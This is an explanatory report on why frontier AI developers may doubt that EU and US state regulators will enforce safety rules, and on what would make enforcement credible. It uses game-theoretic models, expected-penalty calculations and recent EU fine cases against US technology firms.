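# Why firms may doubt AI regulators will enforce and what makes enforcement credible

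## What frontier AI rules demand and what makes a threat credible

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union and three US states, California, New York and Illinois, now have laws that require them to assess and reduce severe risks from their models and to report serious incidents. The laws rely in part on threats. A developer that breaks them may face a fine or a lawsuit and, in the EU, an order to withdraw a model from the market. Whether such a threat changes a developer's behavior depends on whether the developer expects the authorities to carry it out. Economists call this the problem of credible commitment and had studied it for decades in relation to inflation, public debt and pollution before anyone wrote rules for frontier AI.

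Suppose a developer has a new model ready to sell, but its safety team needs six more weeks to finish a test that the law requires. A rival is about to launch, and the managers estimate that waiting would cost €80 million in lost profit. Waiting is cheaper if they expect the regulator to find out and fine the company more than that, but not if they expect a letter, a meeting and a few months' grace to finish the test. Some developers would finish the test before launching anyway, because they think it necessary or worry about their reputation, but for the others the decision depends on what they expect the regulator to do.

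### The binding rules and their sanctions

The EU's AI Act has the heaviest sanctions. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can serve many uses, have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents. The unfinished test in the example would fall under Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Under that article, providers must evaluate models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation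 must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

For the first year these duties carried no public sanction, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The AI Office, the Commission department in charge, can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself with access that includes source code, and then require the provider to act. Under *Article 93* of the Act (European Commission, online text), the required actions can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

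Fines back all three powers. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps fines for intentional or negligent infringements at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap therefore applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph also gives a lower cap of 1% for withholding information or access, but the official text sets the same cap for all grounds for a fine.

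California took a lighter approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a different safety bill, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). The law, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, for instance if a model helped someone build a biological weapon. Developers must also publish a report with each new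 model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 lets the developer decide in its framework how to assess its models and where to set the danger thresholds, and makes breaking that framework punishable. Leaving the test unfinished would therefore violate Californian law if the developer had promised to complete it. The developer may change the promise if it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days.

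*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's Attorney General can sue for them. The section does not explain how to count violations. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

New York and Illinois followed California's model, and both of their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and creates an oversight office that can write further regulations. The state's Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). These ceilings were $10 million and $30 million when the governor signed the law in December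 2025, but an amendment lowered them in March 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois adopted the same $1 million and $3 million ceilings, again with the Attorney General as sole enforcer. Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its duty to have a safety framework starts the same year.

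Maximum penalties are much larger in Europe than in the United States. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $150 million in the EU, but at most $1 million, or 0.02% of revenue, for a single violation in California.

### A game with two moves

A threat is credible if whoever makes it would still choose to carry it out when the time came. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, offers a simple way to check this. In the simplest useful game, the developer moves first and either complies or violates. If it violates, the regulator sees the violation and either punishes or forgives it.

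The numbers below are illustrative. The developer gains €80 million by launching early and has a turnover of €5 billion, so the largest EU fine is €150 million. The regulator's gains and losses are measured in points on an arbitrary scale. It loses 10 points if the public is exposed to an untested model. If it punishes the developer, it loses another 5 through staff time, litigation and the developer's refusal to keep cooperating, but gains 2 from public approval and the warning to other firms.

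| Outcome | Developer (€ million) | Regulator (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 0 | 0 |
| Developer violates, regulator forgives | 80 | −10 |
| Developer violates, regulator punishes | 80 − 150 = −70 | −10 − 5 + 2 = −13 |

We can solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move and working backwards. Once the developer has launched, the regulator has lost 10 points whatever it does next. Punishing the developer would bring its total to −13, while forgiving would leave it at −10, so it forgives. The developer can predict this, so it launches and gets 80 rather than the 0 it would get by not launching.

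A larger fine would not make the threat credible. At €1.5 billion, the last row would be far worse for the developer, but the regulator would still choose the row above it. The threat would become credible if the regulator gained more from punishing. With a gain of 8 points instead of 2, it would end at −7 by punishing and −10 by forgiving, so it would punish. The developer would then face 0 for complying and −70 for not complying, so it would comply, and the regulator would never have to bring the case.

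Let G be the developer's gain from violating the rule and F the fine, and let b and c be the regulator's benefit and cost from punishing. The regulator punishes only if b > c, so the developer complies only if b > c and F > G. Neither condition includes the harm from the violation, though that harm may be the whole reason for the rule, because the regulator decides after the launch, which punishment cannot undo.

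The first version of the game has another solution, in which the regulator announces that it will punish every violation and the developer believes it and complies. This pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its plan alone. The developer would lose €70 million by violating, and the regulator would gain nothing by changing its plan because there is no violation to punish. But the threat is a bluff, since the regulator would not carry it out if the developer did violate the rules.

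The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which excludes bluffs. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point onwards, and a plan meets Selten's standard only if it is the best choice in every subgame, including those nobody expects to reach. "Punish every violation" meets this standard if punishing brings the regulator 8 points, but not if it brings 2.

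The classic answer for a regulator whose threat fails the test comes from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the American economist Thomas Schelling. Someone who threatens an act they would rather not perform has to commit to it beforehand, by making it impossible to back down or making backing down worse for them than going through with it. The other side also has to know about this commitment. In the example, suppose the regulator publicly pledges to punish and would lose 4 points by breaking the pledge. Forgiving would then give it −14 instead of −10, so punishing, at −13, would become the better choice. The pledge only makes one of the regulator's own options worse, yet the regulator ends up better off because the developer now complies.

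### Severe, likely, legitimate and credible

Debates about enforcement often run together four properties that can come apart.

Severity is the size of the sanction. A recall from the EU market is severe, regardless of how likely the Commission is to order one. Severity still matters once a threat is credible. With €80 million at stake, even a certain penalty of $1 million would not make it worthwhile for a developer to wait, so under SB 53 the developer would need another reason to comply, such as the publicity of a lawsuit.

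Likelihood is the chance that a violation ends in a penalty. For that to happen, someone must notice the violation, the regulator must decide to act, and the case must survive in court. Under New York's law, the oversight office can charge $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement. This penalty is small, but its likelihood is probably high because the office can see for itself that a statement is missing.

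Credibility concerns only what the regulator chooses to do once it knows of a violation. If a regulator punishes every violation it discovers but discovers only one in twenty, its threat is credible, but the penalty is unlikely. It needs better detection, and showing more resolve would add little.

A regulator is legitimate if it has lawful authority and uses it fairly. Article 101 provides for this by requiring the Commission to send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply before fining it, and by allowing the Court of Justice to cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Companies that see a regulator as legitimate may obey it without thinking much about penalties. But a legitimate regulator may still choose not to act. For example, California's Attorney General has clear statutory authority to sue under SB 53 but may decide that a case is not worth bringing.

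### Three sources of doubt

Unlike in the two-move game, a frontier AI regulator does not see every violation, the developer does not know the regulator's costs and benefits, and the two meet more than once. A developer can doubt the regulator's threat to enforce for three reasons.

The credibility of a threat depends partly on whether the regulator is able to enforce it. Christoph describes the AI Office unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and the pool of outside experts who could evaluate such models as smaller still. He cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030. The American states face a related difficulty, because developers write the frameworks, run the assessments and report the incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to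 design their own risk management while government bodies verify what they claim, and concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. If an Attorney General cannot tell whether a company ran a promised test properly, it will be hard to prove a violation.

Another question is whether the regulator will want to enforce. Under Article 101, the Commission "may" fine but does not have to. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, its working talks with providers, "a first tool of choice", and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. This is reasonable, because talks can correct a fault in weeks, while a contested fine may take years. But a developer with €80 million at stake may conclude that at first it faces nothing worse than talks. Christoph warns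 that if the early dialogues yield only vague assurances, providers will draw conclusions about the office's willingness to confront them. In the United States, a state that sues also has to consider the federal government's reaction, since Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers.

Finally, credibility depends on whether the regulator's past conduct suggests that it will enforce. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are only months old, so developers have to judge partly by its behaviour elsewhere. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. Christoph sees this as a sign of willingness to enforce, which made other platforms take the law more seriously.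 But none of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year, so a developer whose models are out of date within a year could draw the opposite conclusion. It could also cite the EU's postponement of the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

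Past conduct carries particular weight because a developer can see which cases enforcers have brought and how those cases ended. The other two matters are hard to observe. A developer cannot easily tell whether the AI Office has enough capable evaluators, or how a Commissioner or an Attorney General would weigh a long lawsuit against a quiet settlement.

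## How a firm weighs the chance of being penalised

Before a launch, a developer has to estimate, at least roughly, the chance of a penalty. The standard account of that calculation comes from the American economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if it offers higher expected utility than any other use of their time and resources. Expected utility is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as burglary.

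For a firm that cares only about its average profit, the condition is short. With G again standing for the gain from violating a rule and F for the fine, and with p for the probability that the firm ends up paying it, the firm complies if

G < p × F

The expected penalty is the probability of being penalised multiplied by the size of the penalty. A 10% chance of a $1 billion fine and a 50% chance of a $200 million fine both come to $100 million, so they deter a risk-neutral firm equally. Becker noted a common belief among people with judicial experience that the probability of punishment matters more than its severity. In his theory, this is true of offenders who like taking risks. Managers who dislike risk would react more strongly to the size of the fine.

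Becker defined p as the share of offences that end in conviction. For an AI developer, it helps to split p into the probabilities of four steps, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. The numbers here are invented.

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the violation | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| The law covers it | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The regulator acts | 0.5 | 0.28 |
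| The sanction survives in court | 0.8 | 0.22 |

No single step looks very unlikely, but the developer has only a 22% chance of paying a penalty. The overall chance cannot exceed the lowest probability in the chain. If the regulator acts in half of all cases, the chance would still be only 50% even if every violation were detected, the law had no loopholes and the regulator won every case in court.

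### A month's head start against the fine

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion could make an extra $200 million in profit by releasing a model one month early, before completing a required test. The EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover allows a fine of $600 million, three times the gain, so a developer certain of paying it would wait. If the chance of being fined is 22%, the expected penalty is $132 million, which is less than the gain, so the early launch is profitable.

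Waiting would become the better choice for the developer if the probability of a penalty rose above one third. If the regulator acted in three quarters of cases instead of half, the overall probability would rise to 34%, just above that threshold, and the expected penalty would rise to $202 million.

This calculation overstates the expected penalty, because 3% is the maximum fine. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of the provider's commitments, including those in a code of practice. A developer that finished the missing test a few weeks after launch might expect a fine of a quarter of the maximum, which would reduce its expected penalty to about $34 million.

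If the penalty is $1 million, the maximum in California, the probabilities hardly matter. The early launch earns $200 million in a month, so it covers the penalty in less than four hours. With a 22% chance of paying, the expected penalty would match the gain only if a court counted about 900 violations and imposed the full amount for each.

### Costs beyond the fine

A firm must also consider the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model and, where the law allows, the risk of an injunction, a court order to stop an activity. If the developer earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU, all of it from the new model, a three-month restriction would cost it $1.25 billion in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller but could still exceed the maximum fine.

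Customers may also leave when they learn that a company skipped a safety test. This requires publicity but no ruling, so it depends on fewer steps than a fine does. If publicity would cost the developer $100 million and is as likely as detection, at 80%, it adds $80 million to the expected cost of violating. Adding the $134 million from the EU fine brings the total to $214 million, and the developer waits. With the $1 million penalty instead, the total is about $80 million, and the developer launches.

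Personal liability matters because managers make a company's decisions. A fine on the company falls mainly on its shareholders, while the managers who choose the launch date may earn a bonus from the launch. Article 101 of the EU AI Act provides for fines on providers, so a manager could gain by approving a launch that the company should expect to lose money on. Penalising the responsible manager would align their interests with the company's.

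### Where the chain is weak

Detection depends heavily on the companies themselves. Until August 2026 the European Commission supervised providers through talks and the information that providers supplied. In November 2026 three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the letter and reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, which suggests that it could not count them itself.

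The Commission has several ways to learn what a company does not disclose. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Article 101 allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so a developer that conceals a violation risks a fine for the concealment too. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission may interview company staff during investigations. The Commission has also opened separate reporting channels for the public and businesses, for whistleblowers at AI companies, and for firms that build products on another company's model, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. An employee who knows that a test was skipped may help the Commission detect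 violations more than several extra officials would.

California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. But as Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) point out in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, the legislature removed the bill's requirement for independent safety audits. The Attorney General therefore lacks the yearly outside audits that Illinois will introduce in 2028.

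It can be unclear whether the law covers even serious conduct. For example, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies to a company's internal testing. Coverage also depends on a model's age. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Until then, a developer whose lapse concerns only an older model can put the probability of coverage close to zero.

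Even a determined regulator needs staff to build a case. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 staff in late July 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, gave a slightly higher figure in a parliamentary reply quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She said the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole office. Politis counts 71 people in that unit and the office's regulation and compliance unit combined, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. That would bring the total to roughly 110, compared with the 160 that Pour Demain has recommended by 2030. The new posts may be hard to fill. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes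 recruitment problems, although it also credits the office with attracting some leading technical researchers to the safety unit.

A small staff matters most when several companies break the rules at once. Suppose a contested case occupies nine of the unit's 36 evaluators for a year, so the unit can handle four cases a year. If it detects two violations, both companies can expect a case, but if it detects eight, each company faces only a one-in-two chance, however determined the unit is. But very few companies train the most advanced models, so a few dozen capable evaluators can follow each of them far more closely than a factory inspectorate can follow thousands of plants. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office and can formally alert it to systemic risks.

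California started with fewer technical resources. In November 2025, shortly before most of SB 53's duties took effect, Cease and colleagues reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". An expert can tell the state's lawyers which documents to ask for and whether a company's explanation makes sense, but repeating a frontier developer's tests would take a team and a lot of computing power.

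Under SB 53, the developer chooses the wording of its promises, and a vague promise to carry out "appropriate" testing is much harder to enforce in court than a precise promise to give a named team six weeks with the finished model. In the EU, the Commission has to show intent or negligence, but a developer that appeals a fine takes some risk because the Court of Justice can increase it.

Nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely these steps are. Wilson Sonsini considered it difficult to predict how the AI Office would use its powers. Two developers with the same $200 million at stake could therefore make opposite decisions if one puts the chance of a fine at 20% and the other at 40%.

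### When a larger fine deters less

If only the expected penalty counts, legislators might compensate for a low probability with a larger fine. In Becker's theory this saves public money, because catching and convicting offenders is expensive, while raising the fine in a statute costs almost nothing. But the probability may fall as the fine rises. A developer facing a larger fine will spend more on lawyers and fight for longer. Judges may demand stronger evidence, and officials may hesitate to impose a fine that could cripple a company whose models many businesses use.

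If the EU raised its ceiling from 3% to 12% of turnover, the maximum fine for the developer in the example would be $2.4 billion. If the probability that the regulator acts then fell from 0.5 to 0.1, and the probability that the fine survives in court fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the overall chance of paying would drop from 22% to about 3%. The expected penalty would fall from $134 million to $81 million. In general, a fourfold increase in the fine lowers the expected penalty if it cuts the chance of paying to less than a quarter of what it was.

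How far the probability would fall is an empirical question. The effect should be weaker for a maximum fine than for a fixed one, since a regulator that finds 12% excessive can still impose 2%. But the developer does not know which figure the regulator will choose, so it may resist from the start as if it faced the full 12%.

The power to withdraw a model has a similar weakness, because withdrawal hurts customers who did nothing wrong, and the more customers a model has, the harder it is for a regulator to order its withdrawal. Very large fines for minor violations create a different problem. If the fine for skipping a test is as large as the fine for hiding a dangerous result, a developer that has already skipped the test risks no more by hiding the result as well.

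### Compliance that depends on rivals

So far the gain from violating has been fixed at $200 million, but in practice it depends on what competitors do. A developer loses little by waiting if its rivals also wait, but a lot if they launch. The table shows a developer's profit, in millions of dollars, in an invented example with one rival that has the same payoffs.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
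|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 100 | −50 |
| Developer skips the test | 80 | 20 |

If the rival tests, the developer does best by testing too, because a short lead is worth less to it than avoiding the risk of an accident. If the rival skips the test, the developer does best by skipping it too, since it would otherwise lose customers and still suffer from any public backlash against AI. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, in which either both companies test or neither does. Both companies prefer the first, but each will test only if it is confident enough that the other will. With these numbers, the developer tests if it thinks the chance of its rival testing is above 78%.

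An expected penalty can help here even if it is too small to deter anyone on its own. Suppose it reduces the profit from skipping the test by $30 million. A developer that was sure its rival would skip would still skip too, because it would lose $10 million instead of $50 million. But to choose testing, a developer would now only need to be 44% confident that its rival would test. The rival faces the same penalty and also needs less confidence, which gives each company more reason to trust the other to test. An expected penalty above $70 million would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did.

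Limited staff can reverse this effect. If the regulator can handle only four cases, every additional company that skips the test lowers the expected penalty for the others. A developer that expects widespread violations then has two reasons to skip the test too.

Some races are not assurance games. If skipping the test while the rival tests brought $120 million instead of $80 million, the developer would skip it even if it were certain its rival would test. Only a large enough expected penalty could change its decision.

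Some evidence suggests that people in the industry would accept restraint if it applied to everyone. *Plus de 1 200 salariés d'OpenAI, Google et Anthropic veulent ralentir l'IA* (Boero, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees signed a statement in July 2026 calling for a collective slowdown. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) described the statement as a request for the US government to help bring the slowdown about. But the people who decide on launches may see the payoffs differently from these employees.

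A common rule can give developers the confidence they lack if they expect the authorities to enforce it against the least willing company. Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models when Christoph wrote in May 2026. In its guidelines, the Commission warns companies that have not signed to expect more requests for information. If those requests never came, companies that had signed would have reason to question whether their own effort was worthwhile.

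### Models of mutual commitment

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a related problem between business partners. One company, the generalist, builds a general-purpose model, and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. Both can invest in safety. In the simplest version, a safer product earns more revenue, which the two companies share. Each company pays for its own safety work, and the cost grows with the square of the amount of work it does.

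An example using their formulas shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 4, split equally, and adding x units of safety costs a company x².

| Minimum safety standard | Safety added by generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.6 for the specialist only | 0 | 1.6 | 3.20 | 0.64 |
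| 1.1 for the generalist, 2.2 for the specialist | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

Without a rule, each company adds one unit of safety. A weak standard for the specialist alone lets the generalist stop investing, because the specialist must bring the product up to 1.6 anyway. The product ends up less safe than it would be with no rule. Suitable standards for both companies raise safety and both companies' profits. Without them, each company invests too little because it pays the full cost of its work but receives only half of the revenue, and neither would do more alone. In a larger example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that a standard for specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three uses.

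These results assume penalties so strict that a company can leave the market but cannot sell a product that falls short of the standard, which amounts to a 100% chance of enforcement. The harm comes from a low standard, not from weak enforcement. If the generalist expected the specialist to ignore the standard, it could not leave the safety work to the specialist, and both this harm and the gains from regulating both companies would disappear.

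*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models competition between developers as a race between two of them for a large prize. Following safety precautions costs money and slows a developer down. A developer that ignores them moves faster but risks a disaster in which it loses everything. Developers tend to copy whatever strategy earns the most.

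If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers choose safety without any rule when the risk of disaster is above about 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, they would earn more if all of them were careful, but they drift towards cutting corners. Below 33%, they earn more if they all cut corners.

Han and colleagues found that punishing every unsafe developer helps in the middle range but reduces total earnings in the lowest range. As an alternative, they let developers pledge to work safely. A pledge binds only if both developers make it, and a developer that refuses may take risks without penalty. If a developer breaks its pledge, its competitor or an outside institution can slow it down. This arrangement avoided most of the harm from excessive punishment, and in the middle range it improved safety more than punishment alone.

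The finding applies to frontier AI only with a large reservation, because when a disaster happens in the model, the developer loses its winnings and nobody else is harmed. That is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. When an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on outsiders, so a developer's right to refuse the pledge and carry on is much harder to defend.

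The pledges also need sanctions behind them, because a developer in the model can pledge so that careful developers will cooperate, then cut corners anyway. By November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed a voluntary pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA objected that it had no enforcement behind it (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). SB 53 is closer to what Han and colleagues propose, since California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, although the law requires large developers to have one. But the institution in the model is programmed to punish broken pledges, whereas California's Attorney General can decide not to sue.

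## Why a regulator may back down after a violation

An Attorney General may sincerely promise to sue every developer that breaks its safety framework, yet have good reasons not to sue once a violation has happened. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which arises when the best plan to announce today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to act. The classic paper on the problem, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), shows that even a government that pursues goals everyone agrees on and knows what its policies will do can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by keeping to a rule.

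### Floods and patents

Their simplest example is a flood plain where it would be best for society if nobody built houses. Once houses stand there, dams and levees become worth their high cost. If everyone believed that the government would never build levees, nobody would move in, and the government would never have to refuse anyone protection. But people can predict that the government will protect them once enough of them live there, so they build unless a law prohibits building, and army engineers then put up the levees. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives "no flood relief, period" as a strict rule, but such a rule would keep the plain empty only if people believed it.

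Governments can be tempted to treat patent holders too harshly. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will spend money on research. Once a new drug exists, society would gain if the government broke its promise and let any company make the drug, but inventors who expected this would not do the research. Kydland and Prescott say few people would seriously consider breaking the promise. Economists already compare general patent rules, such as longer or shorter terms, by their effect on future inventions as well as on prices.

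A simplified version of their mathematics shows what goes wrong. Let x stand for what people decide first, such as how much to build, and π for the policy that the government carries out later. Society's welfare, S, depends on both, and x depends on the policy that people expect. A government that decides late takes x as given and adjusts π until a small further change would bring no benefit:

∂S/∂π = 0

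The best plan made in advance also includes the effect of the expected policy on people's decisions:

∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x) × (dx/dπ) = 0

For a safety rule, the extra term is the value of deterrence. The government stops counting this value once people have acted, because nothing the government does then can change x. The two conditions agree only if people ignore the policy they expect, or if their response makes no difference to welfare.

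In Kydland and Prescott's account, a government that takes the whole future into account can still get a poor result, because nothing makes tomorrow's policymakers consider how expectations of their choices affect what people do today. This can happen even if people can only partly predict policy. The paper's best-known application is inflation. If policymakers choose what looks best each year, the public comes to expect high inflation and plans for it, so the country gets the inflation without any fall in unemployment. The scientific background to the 2004 Nobel Prize, which Kydland and Prescott shared, lists tax rates among the other policies with the same problem.

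### From flood plains to AI developers

Applied to a safety rule for AI, the argument has five premises:

1. Before a violation, a threat of punishment that developers believe prevents harm.
2. After a violation, punishment cannot undo the harm.
3. At that point, punishing costs the regulator more than it brings.
4. The regulator is still free to choose and does what is best at that point.
5. The developer can foresee all this.

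If all five hold, the developer expects forgiveness and the threat does not deter it.

The two-move game described earlier has this structure and is one-shot, meaning that the two sides meet only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer gains 10 by violating the rule and would lose 30 if punished. The regulator loses 12 by punishing and gains an immediate benefit of 5. It counts the harm from the violation as a loss of 40.

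| Outcome | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 0 | 0 |
| Developer violates, regulator forgives | 10 | −40 |
| Developer violates, regulator punishes | 10 − 30 = −20 | −40 − 12 + 5 = −47 |

Before any violation, the regulator's best plan is to punish every violation, since a developer that believed this would comply. Once a violation has happened, however, the regulator's payoff is −40 if it forgives and −47 if it punishes, so it forgives. The developer foresees this and breaks the rules.

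The regulator suffers a harm of 40 because punishing would leave it 7 points worse off than forgiving. Making punishment more than 7 points more attractive to the regulator would therefore prevent the whole harm. The developer would comply if it thought the chance of punishment was above one third.

Real regulators have more than two options. Suppose a quick settlement with a small fine costs the regulator 3, brings it 4 and takes 8 from the developer. The regulator now prefers settling to forgiving and ends up at −39. But the developer still keeps 2 of its 10, so it violates. Such a settlement is a form of forbearance, which means not sanctioning a known violation or sanctioning it less than the law allows. Outsiders can find it hard to recognise, because the regulator has opened a case and announced a fine.

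### What it costs to punish a frontier developer

The premise that punishment comes too late fits some violations better than others. If a developer skips a test and leaves the model on the market, the public remains exposed, so an order to restrict the model can still prevent harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) develops a related idea in a mathematical model of a regulator who limits how far a developer may take a technology but cannot promise to leave the policy alone later. It finds an adaptive limit that the regulator would have no reason to abandon, whatever the developer had done before. A limit on future steps is easier to keep than a threat to punish past ones, because enforcing the limit is still useful when the time comes. But a developer that skipped a test can remove the regulator's reason to restrict the model by finishing the test as soon as the regulator calls, which leaves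 only a fine for a past violation.

Some sanctions are harder for a regulator to impose than others. A fine leaves the model running, while a withdrawal also hurts the model's customers, which may include the government. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A ministry that relies on a developer's models has a reason to oppose their withdrawal and can lobby the regulator from inside the government.

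Officials may also fear that strict enforcement would make their country fall behind in AI. A government that sees AI as a source of military or economic power may think that a six-week delay helps a rival more than it improves safety. Developers have an interest in encouraging this fear. The risk of falling behind is a weak argument against a fine that a large company could pay out of a few weeks' revenue, but a stronger one against an order to stop training or selling a model.

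Litigation can add years to enforcement. The European Commission fined Google $4.5 billion over its Android system in 2018. As of July 2026, Google had only recently lost its appeal (McNeil, 2026, *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown*). Officials who open such a case do the work and take the criticism, but they may have left by the time the Commission wins.

The argument also requires a regulator that is free to choose, and neither the Commission nor California's Attorney General has to act on a violation. It is less certain that a developer can foresee the regulator's choice. Frontier developers employ lobbyists and former officials who know how governments weigh such decisions, but developers cannot directly see what the regulator stands to gain or lose. In the game, a regulator that would forgive a violation can still deter a developer that puts the chance of punishment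 at 40%, but only until a developer violates the rule and goes unpunished.

### American tariff threats and European fines

Of the reasons a regulator may back down, the threat of foreign retaliation has the best recent evidence. Since 2025, the European Commission has repeatedly fined American technology companies, and President Donald Trump has threatened tariffs in response.

The first fines in this period came in April 2025, when the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest online platforms. The decisions had been due in March but slipped as the trade war escalated, according to the Associated Press' *The European Union hits Apple and Meta with 700 million euros* (2025). The fines were also small. Apple's was about 0.15% of its worldwide turnover, while the DMA allows up to 10%. Bloomberg linked the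 modest fines to Trump's threats in its headline, *Apple, Meta Hit by Modest EU Tech Fines After Trump Threats* (2025), and the digital rights organisation EDRi doubted in *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025) that such low fines would change the companies' behaviour.

However, the low fines do not prove that the threats worked, because they were the first under a new law and the Commission might have started low anyway. It also ordered both companies to change their conduct within 60 days or face periodic payments. Meta's head of global affairs compared the forced change in its business model to "a multibillion-dollar tariff", which suggests that the order worried the company more than the €200 million fine.

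The Commission hesitated more openly in September 2025. It told Google on a Friday that it would conclude a four-year investigation of the company's advertising technology the following Monday. *Google's adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions* (Crofts, Vasant and Hirst, 2025) reported that the Commission suspended the decision hours before the announcement. The EU was waiting for the US to cut tariffs on European cars from 27.5% to 15%. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, opposed fining Google that day, while Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, wanted to go ahead. Bloomberg's *Google's Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025) added that senior figures outside the competition team worried about the decision's severity as well as its timing.

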